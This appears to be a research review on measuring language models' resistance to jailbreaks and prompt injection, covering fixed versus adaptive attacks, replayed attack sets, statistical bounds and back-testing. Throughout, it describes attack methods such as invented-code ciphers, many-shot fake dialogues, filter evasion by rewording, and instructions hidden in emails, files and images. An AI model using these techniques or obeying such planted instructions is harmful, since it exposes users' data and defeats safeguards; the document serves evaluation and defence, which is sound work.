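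Among tests of recent commercial models, the red-team study of Anthropic's models found the widest gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Franco (2026) later extended the study to Fable 5.1 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. He applied six well-known fixed transformations, such as encodings, ciphers and stock role play, to 7,826 harmful requests. The transformations succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Tree search (TAP), which adapts to the target's replies, succeeded on 8.52% and 5.02% of the requests, respectively.

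The fifty-fold difference between the two percentages on Opus 4.8 isn't a like-for-like comparison, because they have different denominators. The fixed rate counts six attempts per request, one for each transformation, while the tree search rate counts each request once, however many prompts the search tried. The 80 fixed attacks that worked on Opus 4.8 covered at most 80 requests, or about 1%, so the search's success rate per request was at least eight times as high. On Fable 5, it was at least 23 times as high.

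Attacks sometimes did nearly as well without feedback from the target. Franco also had the attacker model rewrite each request once as a persuasive case, without seeing any reply. On Fable 5.1, this succeeded 7.63% of the time, compared with 8.75% for tree search. FAR.AI's researchers would class such an attack as static. The fixed transformations may therefore have done poorly as much because they were old and well known as because they were fixed. A tester without the resources for an adaptive search can still learn a lot from newly written attacks.

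GPT-5.6 is much more secure but shows the same pattern. It resisted all the human attacks in the 2025 Arena set but not all of GPT-Red's new ones. Wallace and colleagues also tested it on a harder collection, which included strong GPT-Red attacks that they had kept out of training and whole types of task that GPT-5.6 had not trained on. It resisted between just over half and 89% of these, depending on the group, although grading errors account for some of the apparent failures. Its score therefore depended on how new and how strong the attacks were.

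### Why a score might be low

Old attacks may fail on a newer model because the model is hard to manipulate, because it trained on those attacks, because it refuses anything that looks like an attack, or because a filter recognises their wording. A tester can tell these explanations apart with a few extra runs.

**Training on the same attacks.** Competition data often goes to the companies whose models the participants attacked. According to Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, developers receive the Arena's attacks on their own models and on open ones so that they can train defences, and the organisers keep the rest for future tests. A large gap between a model's scores on the shared and held-back attacks would suggest that it had learnt the particular texts of the shared ones.

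A small gap would be harder to interpret. The organisers share attacks according to which model they beat, but the Arena's simulation trick worked on nine models with nearly the same text. If one of those models is open, every developer receives a close copy of attacks that the organisers are holding back. A cleaner test would either share all the versions of a trick or hold them all back.

Training on attacks does not always produce such narrow protection. Nasr and colleagues found that three defences trained on ready-made attacks failed almost completely. They compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training gave meaningful protection only when the attacker kept searching for new weaknesses as the model learnt. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 in a similar way, against attacks from GPT-Red, and Wallace and colleagues treated the Arena's human attacks as held out. Memorising the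 text of those attacks therefore cannot explain GPT-5.6's perfect score, though training against GPT-Red may have exposed it to many of the same techniques.

Filters often learn the wording of past attacks, many of which give the agent a direct order. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* describes a search that got past such a filter by turning the order into a noun phrase inside an ordinary sentence, which kept the harmful task but removed the command. Nasr and colleagues used the filters' confidence scores to guide their attacks, and got more than 90% of them past three filters and 71% past a fourth, PIGuard.

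To check for this, a tester can paraphrase each old attack while keeping its technique, and run both versions. If the paraphrases succeed much more often, the system was blocking the wording. The typos that revived old jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 in 2023 were a crude version of this test. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers, many of whom copy old texts.

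The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sends each harmful request to a model twice, once plainly and once inside a known jailbreak. Across eight open models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the jailbreak. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers when the request came inside a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models might be truly robust, might not have understood the altered request, or might have refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak. The judge may also have made errors.

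The plain request is a useful control, but to distinguish these explanations the tester also needs to put a harmless request inside the same jailbreak. A model that refuses to add 1 and 1 inside the jailbreak, as GPT-3.5 did, is reacting to the jailbreak's appearance.

Franco's results show how much silence can affect a comparison. The models often returned nothing at all, so he also calculated success rates for only those attempts that drew a reply:

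| Model | Attempts with a reply, both attacks | Tree search, all attempts | Tree search, replies only | Persuasion, all attempts | Persuasion, replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 8.52% | 10.13% | 3.00% | 3.07% |
| Fable 5 | 56.1% | 5.02% | 9.74% | 0.42% | 0.69% |
| Fable 5.1 | 76.4% | 8.75% | 12.07% | 7.63% | 9.50% |

Against tree search, Fable 5 looks 41% better than Opus 4.8 across all attempts, but only 4% better across attempts where both models replied. Nearly all of its advantage came from not replying. Persuasion attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, even among replies, so missing replies cannot explain that difference.

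The adjustment is rough. The last column still includes many refusals, because a written refusal counts as a reply. The two models also left different prompts unanswered, so the prompts Fable 5 answered may have been easier or harder than those the other model answered. All 7,826 requests were harmful, so not replying was always safe. The results don't show whether Fable 5 also leaves harmless requests unanswered.

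Refusal is easier to detect in agents because the user has given them a legitimate task. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* uses three measures: how often the attack succeeds, how often the agent finishes the user's task despite the attack, and how often it finishes when there is no attack. If an agent stopped work whenever an email looked odd, no attack would succeed, but the agent would often fail to finish the user's task when attacked.

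Real robustness is the best explanation for old attacks failing when the model also resists paraphrases, held-back attacks and newly written ones, and still does its ordinary work. Robustness is a matter of degree. GPT-5.6 is clearly more robust than earlier OpenAI models against both old and new attacks, though some new ones still succeed.

### Catching regressions and ranking models

People who favour replays can accept all this and reply that they use them to check whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability and which of two models is safer, rather than to predict future breaches.

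There is good evidence that replays catch regressions. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's score for resisting known prompt injections fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. The failure rate therefore rose about eighteen-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. Wallace and colleagues, however, found steady improvement when they had GPT-Red attack each model from GPT-5.3 onwards on the Arena's scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios, so both results can be right, but a developer who relied on GPT-Red alone could have missed the regression.

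The same models faced both live attackers and the replay in the Arena, so we can compare how the two rank them. In the live contest, attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. The Claude models also did best overall in the replay, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. The open models and Amazon's Nova models were generally weaker in both the live contest and the replay.

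The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was easily the weakest model in the contest, with an attack success rate of 8.5%, but did better than Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier in the replay. Its contest result was due in large part to scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots, where attackers succeeded 16.2% of the time. The replay set included at most nine attacks from each scenario for each model, so this weakness probably counted for less. A replay can therefore hide a severe problem in one area even when it ranks the models roughly correctly.

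The agreement with the live rates may be less impressive than it looks, because the attacks came from the same contest. Weak models supplied more attacks, and an attack has a good chance of working again on the model it first worked on, but this explains only a little of the agreement. If half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own attacks worked again, they would account for about 6 of its 45 percentage points. The shared scenarios and participants are a bigger limitation, because another group of attackers might have found different weaknesses.

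In Franco's study, Fable 5 resisted the old transformations, tree search and persuasion better than Opus 4.8 did, so the overall ranking was the same under quite different attacks. But an overall ranking can be a bad guide to a particular use. On requests for misinformation, tree search and persuasion together succeeded more often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8.

Rankings of defences have held up much less well. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence which stops almost every attack in a public test set often gives way more easily than most once someone writes new attacks for it. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign looked strongest against fixed attacks in the tests on Qwen3-4B, yet adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. A likely reason is that people often know the public attacks when they design defences. By contrast, the Arena's models could not have been trained on the attacks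 used there, because participants had only just written them. Replays seem to rank systems reasonably well when the attacks are new to all of them, but less reliably as developers gain access to the attacks.

### The rule of three

Even when no attack succeeds, the true success rate may be above zero. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no successes, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After 100 operations without a certain complication, a surgeon should allow for a risk of up to 3%.

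The rule follows from a short calculation. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for n above 30, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe it as very accurate for large n. For 30 trials, the rule gives a limit of 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%. The rule also gives the 2.3% limit for Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios.

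The harder problem is deciding what n is. Suppose that a new model resists all 2,679 attacks in the Arena set. The limit depends on which results the tester is willing to treat as independent:

| What counts as one trial | n | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack | 2,679 | 0.11% |
| Each combination of source model and scenario | About 380 | 0.8% |
| Each scenario | 41 | 7.3% |

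The number of separate pieces of evidence is somewhere between the number of scenarios and the number of attacks. Many attacks are versions of the same trick. The simulation trick alone had 63 successful versions in the contest, and a model that has learnt to ignore one will probably ignore the others, so 63 failures should not count as 63 pieces of evidence. But each scenario should count as more than one, because people attacked it in many different ways.

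Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If the trials come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results in the same group, then n trials are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For the 63 versions of the simulation trick, a correlation of 0.5 gives 63/32, so they are worth about two independent attacks. With a correlation of 1 they are worth one. A tester cannot estimate r from a replay in which everything failed, because the results do not vary. The best available estimate comes from an older model on which some of the attacks worked.

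If an attack fails a hundred times in one scenario, that is good evidence about that scenario but weak evidence about others. If Opus 4.5's 4.7% failure rate had applied equally and independently to every attempt, at least one attack would have succeeded 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The Decoder reports 33.6% and 63%. Attacks apparently kept failing in some scenarios and succeeded fairly quickly in others.

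Even with the right n, the limit covers only attacks like those in the set. Surgeons can apply the rule of three to their next patients because those patients will probably resemble the previous ones, but attackers have every reason to try something different once the old attacks stop working. If OpenAI ran all 2,679 attacks on GPT-5.6, its perfect score would at best put the success rate of such attacks below 0.11%. Wallace and colleagues report only that GPT-Red's new attacks on the same scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. If the new attacks succeeded 1% of the time, that would be nine times the limit, even though the limit would still hold for the old attacks.

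## Attacks that become possible as models improve

An attack can fail because the model is too weak to do what the attack requires. Suppose someone in 2023 writes a forbidden request in an invented code. The model cannot follow the code and replies with gibberish, so the attacker gives up and posts nothing. A few years later, a stronger model can read the code easily, but the attack is in no collection because it never worked on the older models. Testers who only replay collected attacks will not find it, however careful they are.

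New attacks can come from new abilities or from new exposure. A new ability is something the model can now do, such as following an invented code or learning from a very long input. New exposure is a connection that gives attackers another way in or gives the model more to damage, such as a tool, a shared file, a view of a screen or a memory that lasts between conversations. Testers can often prepare for new exposure with an old model, for example by connecting it to an inbox and collecting email attacks that work on it. They can't collect attacks that rely on a new ability this way, because those attacks fail on a model that can't understand them.

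### Invented codes

*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2025) describes an attack designed around one such ability. A program makes up a random code in which letters stand for other letters or for numbers. The prompt explains the code, gives ten example translations and ends with a harmful request in code. The model answers in code, and the program translates the answer back. The program can make the code harder by changing more letters or using longer numbers.

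The weaker models understood and refused requests written in an easy code, but wrote nonsense when the code was very hard. The attack worked best with codes of medium difficulty, which a model could follow while often failing to refuse the request. Stronger models could handle harder codes.

The researchers tried 320 harmful requests, with up to 20 codes for each request on the Claude models. They compared the results with those of 11 encodings from earlier research, counting a request as answered if any of the 11 worked:

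| Model | 11 known encodings | Invented codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.9% | 86.3% |

Sonnet, the more capable model, looked about twice as safe as Haiku against the known encodings, but it was slightly less safe against the invented codes. A tester with only the known encodings would have wrongly ranked Sonnet as the safer model.

Huang and colleagues conclude that "more capable models are more severely jailbroken", but the evidence is mixed. In a smaller experiment on 35 requests, the most capable model in each family had the highest peak success rate. On the full set of requests, the attack succeeded less often on GPT-4o (59.1%) than on the weaker GPT-4o mini (64.1%), even though it had slightly more tries on GPT-4o.

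There is better evidence that a successful attack gets more useful answers from a stronger model. In an Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put harmless biology and other science questions inside 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its usual accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. An old attack can therefore do more harm on a new model even if its success rate stays the same. However, most of these jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters.

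### Codes in 2026

Attacks that use an invented code have worked on a later model after failing on its predecessor. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) taught models a code that swaps pairs of letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash replied with vague text or gibberish, but a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers in all five trials once the code had ten swaps. GPT-4.1 also produced gibberish. GPT-5.5 could use the code but usually refused, and the attack succeeded in one of five trials. It succeeded in all five when combined with a known jailbreak.

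Five trials are enough to show that the two Gemini models behaved differently. An attack that works more than 45% of the time would rarely fail five times in a row, and one that works less than 55% of the time would rarely succeed five times in a row. The trials do not show how well the attack would work across many kinds of request.

The older models answered in gibberish, but an easier code might still have worked on them. Huang and colleagues had already broken GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, with codes that changed only eight letters, compared with 20 for ten swaps. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 36 versions of bijection learning on each of three small open models and found that success depended heavily on the version. The best one worked 17% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 81% on Mistral-7B. A tester should try several levels of difficulty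 before deciding that a model lacks the ability.

The attack still worked on some 2026 models, but under narrower conditions. Rivasseau switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, because a model that reasons before answering translates the request into plain English, where its safety training applies. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, returns an error if a user tries to switch reasoning off. Rivasseau expects Claude 5 models to be mostly safe from this version of the attack, though coded text may still get past filters.

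### Very long inputs

Many-shot jailbreaking depends on how much text a model can read at once. The attacker writes a long fake conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds the real question at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that five examples did not work at all on Claude 2.0 but 256 worked consistently. The longest attacks ran to nearly 70,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), 17 times as many as Llama 2 could read.

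The effect of adding examples follows a power law. If P is the probability of a particular harmful answer and n is the number of examples, then on average

−ln P = C/n^α + K

C determines how unlikely the answer is at first, α determines how quickly the model learns from the examples, and K is a limit that more examples cannot overcome. In tests on Claude models of different sizes, larger models tended to have a higher α, so they needed fewer examples. Ordinary safety training made the answer less likely at first (a higher C) but did not slow the model's learning from the examples (a lower α).

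To see what this means for a test, suppose that α is 0.5, K is zero and safety training doubles C from 6 to 12:

| Examples | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 22% | 5% |
| 64 | 47% | 22% |
| 256 | 69% | 47% |
| 1,024 | 83% | 69% |

With four examples, the training appears to have almost solved the problem. But an attacker can undo its effect by using four times as many examples, if the model can read that much. A set of attacks collected on models that accept only short inputs would contain only those in the first row or two.

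Filters and changes to the incoming prompt may work better than training alone. Schaeffer, who co-wrote the paper, reports that modifying the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

Many-shot jailbreaking still works on some recent models. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) compared it with a new attack. With 256 examples, many-shot jailbreaking had an average success rate of 68.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 2.5% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5, and zero on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the much older GPT-4o. All these models can read the very long inputs that the attack requires, so that ability alone does not determine whether it succeeds.

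The examples in a many-shot attack may not always be necessary. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length mattered most, and that even random filler text could weaken a model's safeguards. But length alone does not reliably defeat the safeguards of the newest models. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) introduced a method that places a harmful request in a long, harmless text. In He and Li's tests, this method succeeded at most 3% of the time on the three commercial frontier models.

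### Tools, images and screens

An agent that reads email can fail in ways that a chat model cannot. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, gives the example of an email that tells Gemini to forward the user's private messages. Even a model that refused every harmful request might obey, because forwarding an email is normally a legitimate task. To refuse, the model has to recognize that the instruction came from the email's sender, not the user. Jailbreaks collected from chat cannot test this, because they ask for things that the model should refuse whoever asks.

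Images can create a similar gap. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared two generations of models from several developers. For OpenAI's GPT models, attack success fell by 4% on text alone, so a tester using only text would have reported an improvement. But attack success rose by 18% on inputs that included images, and by 8% overall.

The risk also varies by type of tool. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time when agents used tools such as email, 3.13% when they operated a computer through its screen, and 2.51% when they wrote code. A test set of mostly coding attacks would be a poor measure of an email assistant's risk.

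New abilities can make an existing vulnerability more dangerous. *Silent Egress* (2026) argues that a model that uses tools reliably is more likely to complete an attacker's instructions, and that better reasoning makes multi-step attacks easier to carry out. Its experiments used only a small model, so they did not test this. *DECEPTICON* (2025) provides some direct evidence by testing agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. More capable agents were more likely to be manipulated, and so were agents that reasoned for longer, because they gave more weight to the misleading information.

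### Why capability can both help and hurt

Capability often makes models harder to attack, as Panfilov and colleagues found with targets more capable than their attackers. This is compatible with the results on codes and long inputs, because an attack has to pass two hurdles. Let u be the chance that the model can understand the attack and carry it out, and d the chance that its training or filters then stop it. The attack's success rate is

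s = u(1 − d)

Suppose u is the probability that a model is capable enough to follow an attack, and d is the probability that it then resists. If a weak model has u = 5% and d = 20%, the attack works 4% of the time. On a stronger model with u = 90% and d = 50%, it works 45% of the time. On a third model with u = 100% and d = 95%, it works 5% of the time. The weakest and strongest models have almost the same score, but the weak one is protected mainly by its inability to follow the attack. Its results also reveal very little about d, because it could follow so few of the attacks that its resistance was rarely tested.

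Attacks can succeed less often on a small model than on more capable ones. On the prompt-injection benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time on the small GPT-5-Nano, 26.3% on GPT-5 and 12.6% on the later GPT-5.4. The benchmark does not show why, but Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar case. It says some attacks had low success on the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite probably because the model was less capable, not because it was more resilient.

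Training can matter more than size. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found that injections succeeded 47.0% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, 42.5% on a compressed 14-billion-parameter version, and 27.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, which did about as well on the ordinary task. Size does not explain Llama's lower rate, so differences in training are a plausible cause. Shi and colleagues found that training Gemini on attacks made it more robust without noticeably harming its other abilities.

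Extra reasoning can make models more robust, but it also gives attackers a new target. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that the gain in robustness is largest for models that are already robust. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an attack that tries to make a model think less. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made models less robust when attackers could see the reasoning.

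### New ability or worse training?

A weakness that first appears in a later model may not come from a new ability. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran an automated search for attacks on four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The search succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Each model had only three runs, so these differences are suggestive rather than conclusive. Gemma 3 also gave harmful answers to 11.3% of plain requests with no attack added, compared with 5.2% for Gemma 2. Understanding a plain request takes no special ability, so weaker safety training is the more likely explanation. Replaying attacks found on the other generations would have missed most of the problem, because they worked on Gemma 3 only 4.5–6.7% of the time.

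A change in the attacker can also be mistaken for a change in the target. One-shot persuasion worked far better on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, but *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* notes that a newer attacker model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1. Better prompts may explain some of the difference.

A harmless question can help show why an attack failed on an older model. If the model cannot answer "What is the capital of France?" in an invented code, it lacks the ability that the attack needs. If it answers that question but refuses a harmful one, its training or filters are protecting it. Testers should therefore record whether each failed attack ended in a refusal or in gibberish, because those that ended in gibberish are most worth retrying on a more capable model.

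### A chat model gains email and files

To find what an old set cannot test, a tester can compare the new system with the models that supplied the attacks:

1. List everything the new system can do or reach that the source models could not.
2. For each item, write down how an attacker might use it.
3. Mark whether the old attacks can test that idea as they are, could do so after changes, or cannot test it at all.

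Suppose a company has a set of jailbreaks that worked on text-only chat models that took short inputs. Its new assistant can also read and send email, and open and edit files, including long documents and pictures.

| What is new | Attack hypothesis | Can the old set test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads email from strangers | The assistant obeys an instruction in a message | No, because users typed all the old attacks |
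| Sends email | An attacker gets it to send out private information | No, because the old tests score only written answers |
| Opens shared files | It obeys an instruction in a comment or file name | No |
| Edits files | It damages a document, or saves an instruction that it obeys later | No |
| Reads pictures | It obeys text inside an image | No |
| Reads long documents | Many bad examples change its behaviour | After changes, if the set has a short version to lengthen |
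| Follows more complex instructions | It answers a harmful request in an invented code | After changes, by retrying attacks that produced gibberish |

The company can still use the old set to check whether ordinary jailbreaks work in the chat window, but it cannot use it to test five of the seven new items. If the company reports only that the assistant resisted 99% of the attacks, customers may assume that the figure covers email.

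The tester should also consider the 21 possible pairs of items. An assistant that can read email but not send it may write a misleading summary, while one that can do both may forward the user's private messages to a stranger. An attacker could also use an email to instruct the assistant to save a note in a file, which then affects a later conversation.

Each hypothesis needs a new test, which can start harmlessly. The tester could hide an instruction to write "banana" in an email, a file comment and a picture, then ask the assistant to summarise each one. If the assistant obeys any of them, the tester can try more serious goals by the same route in a simulated inbox. If it obeys none, the tester still has to try stronger attacks, because the failure of a crude instruction is weak evidence of safety.

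The list will be incomplete, because a developer usually announces a new email tool but may not know that a model has become able to converse in an invented code. The tester can look for unannounced abilities by giving the old and new models the same harmless tasks in unusual forms, such as codes, rare languages and very long documents. Any form that only the new model can handle belongs on the list.

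## Checking whether a set predicts later failures of machine-learning systems

People often use a score on an attack set to predict how a new system will hold up. A tester can check such predictions by picking a past date, rebuilding the set as it stood then, and comparing its scores with what attackers did afterwards. This is called a back-test, and investors use the same method to try out trading rules on old prices.

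### Running a back-test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a cut-off date and keep only the attacks that were on record by then.
2. Settle the judge, the number of attempts per attack, the technique labels and the weights, without using anything that came out later.
3. Run the set on models that came out after the cut-off, and write down the ranking and breach rates it predicts.
4. Collect the breaches that other people later found in those models, along with the number of attempts they made.
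5. Compare the predictions with the breaches.

Knowledge of later attacks can influence a back-test without the tester noticing. A tester who knows that forged reasoning became important in 2026 may give it a separate label in a set that supposedly dates from 2024. A language model used to write or label the attacks may have descriptions of later ones in its training data, so it should also date from before the cut-off. Developers may have trained the new models on the attacks in the set, but the tester should not remove the effect of that training. Developers will probably train on the next set too, so a back-test that removed the effect would make old attacks look more predictive than they are.

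The fourth step is the hardest. Forum posts and incident reports rarely record failed attempts, so the rate will usually have to come from a public contest, which covers only its own scenarios and participants. The people who find the later breaches also need to work independently of the set. If they start from its attacks, they will tend to rediscover its techniques, and the set will seem more predictive than it is.

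Evaluators should also compare the set's predictions with a simple guess, such as that attackers will breach each new model as often as they breached its predecessor. If the predictions are no more accurate than that guess, running the set has added little.

A set can predict some things well and others badly, so the comparison needs separate measures for ranking, rate and techniques. For ranking, Kendall's tau takes the models two at a time. If the set and the later breaches disagree about the order of D pairs out of N, then

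τ = 1 − 2D/N

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a set unrelated to later breaches would score about zero.

The tester can report both the gap between the predicted and observed rates in percentage points and the observed rate divided by the predicted one. Both are useful because an error of two points hardly matters at a rate of 40% but is very large at 0.1%.

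To check coverage of techniques, the tester labels each later breach by technique and calculates what share of those techniques the set already contained at the cut-off. A second calculation that weights each technique by the number of breaches it caused is also useful, because the set may contain most of the later techniques but lack the one that caused the most breaches. As with the Good-Turing estimate, broad labels make the set look more complete than narrow ones do.

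### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a tester freezes a set of attacks in January and runs it on four models released in the spring. In the autumn, a contest records how often people breach each model.

| Model | Rate the set predicted | Rate in the contest | Contest rate ÷ predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |
| Birch | 2% | 9% | 4.5 |
| Cedar | 4% | 15% | 3.8 |
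| Elm | 8% | 22% | 2.8 |

The set put all six pairs of models in the right order, so τ is 1. Its rates were too low by an average of 9.25 percentage points. A company that used the set to choose a model would have picked Ash, the best choice. A company that hired enough staff to handle breaches on 1% of attempts would have had six times as many breaches as it planned for.

Multiplying every prediction by four would not fix this, because it would raise Elm's figure to 32%, which is ten points too high, and Ash's to 4%, which is still too low. In this example the set is most misleading about the safest model. This could easily happen in practice if the model's developer had trained it on known attacks.

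Suppose also that the contest's breaches used 20 techniques. Twelve were in the set, and the other eight caused 70% of the breaches. The set would then contain 60% of the later techniques, but those techniques would account for only 30% of the later breaches.

Four models are too few to prove much. They can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a set with no predictive value would match the correct order by chance about 4% of the time. With three models, it would do so one time in six.

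### A detector trained on one month of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested a jailbreak detector forward in time, using data from 2023. The detector is a small language model that they trained to recognise jailbreaks before the prompts reach the main model. It can show how quickly attacks change, although it is not an attack set. If it was trained only on attacks from one month, the later attacks it misses are those that did not look enough like them.

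The data ran from late February to December 2023 and contained about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from the "Do Anything Now" collection, which the researchers relabelled by hand. To simulate what people might have used, they drew the other 3,000 from 76 jailbreaks in archived copies of the JailbreakChat website, taking ten samples for each day. Half the time, on average, they chose in proportion to a jailbreak's votes, to imitate a novice who picks something popular. Otherwise they chose in proportion to how fast the votes were rising, to imitate an experienced user who follows trends. They paired nearly every jailbreak with a different harmful request.

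The detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers compared it with a detector that they retrained every week. Each week, this detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added them to its training data as though every label were correct. In the last month of data, with both detectors set to raise a false alarm on one ordinary prompt in 1,000, the fixed detector missed 5.5% of jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Over the whole period, retraining on human labels would have worked no better than retraining on the detector's own.

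This worked because the attacks changed gradually. Most new jailbreaks were similar enough to recent ones for the detector to label them correctly, and training on them prepared it for the next ones. But the detector needed enough human labels to start with. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month, and allowed three false alarms in 1,000, weekly retraining caught 97.3% of jailbreaks and monthly retraining caught 95.6%. A detector they never retrained caught 95.5%, so monthly retraining barely helped.

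Piet and colleagues emphasise that the fixed detector got worse over time, as malware detectors do. Its misses rose more than 25-fold, but after nine months, one month of examples was still enough to recognise about 19 jailbreaks in 20. This suggests that a collection of general-purpose jailbreaks like those people wrote and shared online in 2023 goes out of date over months rather than days, and that small, frequent updates can keep it current.

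The simulation probably makes the change look slower than it was. Drawing 3,000 samples from 76 texts repeats each text about 39 times on average, so a detector could often succeed by recognising a text that had already appeared with a different request attached. Real users may have altered the texts more than the simulation did. Votes are also an imperfect measure of use, since people can vote for a jailbreak without using it, or use it without voting.

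Piet and colleagues left out attacks spread over several turns, attacks that work for only one request, and attacks from automated search. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it. To see how much the missing kinds might matter, they tested the retrained detector on two automated attacks that were not in their data, GCG and AutoDAN. The detector had kept up with human jailbreaks for months, but among the attacks that drew a harmful answer, it caught only 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN.

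A second method worked better because it did not depend on what an attack looked like. When a prompt got a harmful answer, a program replaced the harmful request with ten others and counted the types of harmful answer that came back. This method caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks. On the human jailbreaks, it was less accurate than the retrained detector, missing 4.1% of the successful ones and raising ten false alarms per 1,000 ordinary prompts.

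The study is evidence about how quickly the attacks changed, but not how the chat models did. So it can't show whether a set of attacks from early 2023 would have ranked that year's later models correctly or predicted how often people would breach them.

### Attacks chosen on four models and tried on others

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, instead kept the attacks the same and changed the models. They started with 200 harmful requests and ran several published attack methods on four small open models (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2). They then selected 500 attacks from the resulting large pool to form a fixed set. One selection method ranked the attacks by how many of the four models each one beat, and another chose the best attacks for each request in turn.

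They then ran the sets on ten models that had not been used to make them. For each set, they measured the average attack success rate and how many of the 45 pairs of models could be told apart. A pair counted if the margins of error around the two models' success rates did not overlap.

| Set | Average success on ten new models | Pairs of models told apart |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 34 of 45 |
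| "Do Anything Now" prompts | 27.4% | 34 of 45 |
| WildJailbreaks | 63.2% | 39 of 45 |
| New pool, random choice | 53.1% | 39 of 45 |
| New pool, attacks that beat the most models | 81.8% | 32 of 45 |
| New pool, best attacks for each request | 73.3% | 38 of 45 |

The last three rows draw on the same pool, so the rise from 53.1% to 81.8% comes entirely from selection. Attacks that beat several of the four small models were much more likely to beat other models. Selecting for success also made models harder to tell apart, because their scores bunch together when most attacks beat most models. The set with the highest success rate distinguished fewer pairs of models than any of the three older sets in the table. A tester who wants to rank models would do better with the last set in the table, or with WildJailbreaks.

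In a wider test on 13 held-out models, the attacks that had worked on the most models succeeded more than 60% of the time on each one, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Only two of the 13, both versions of Gemma 3, belonged to a newer generation of a family that had supplied attacks, and 97.4% of the attacks succeeded on the larger one. This is good evidence that the attacks transferred to one developer's next generation, but most of the test measured transfer to other sizes, families and specialised versions.

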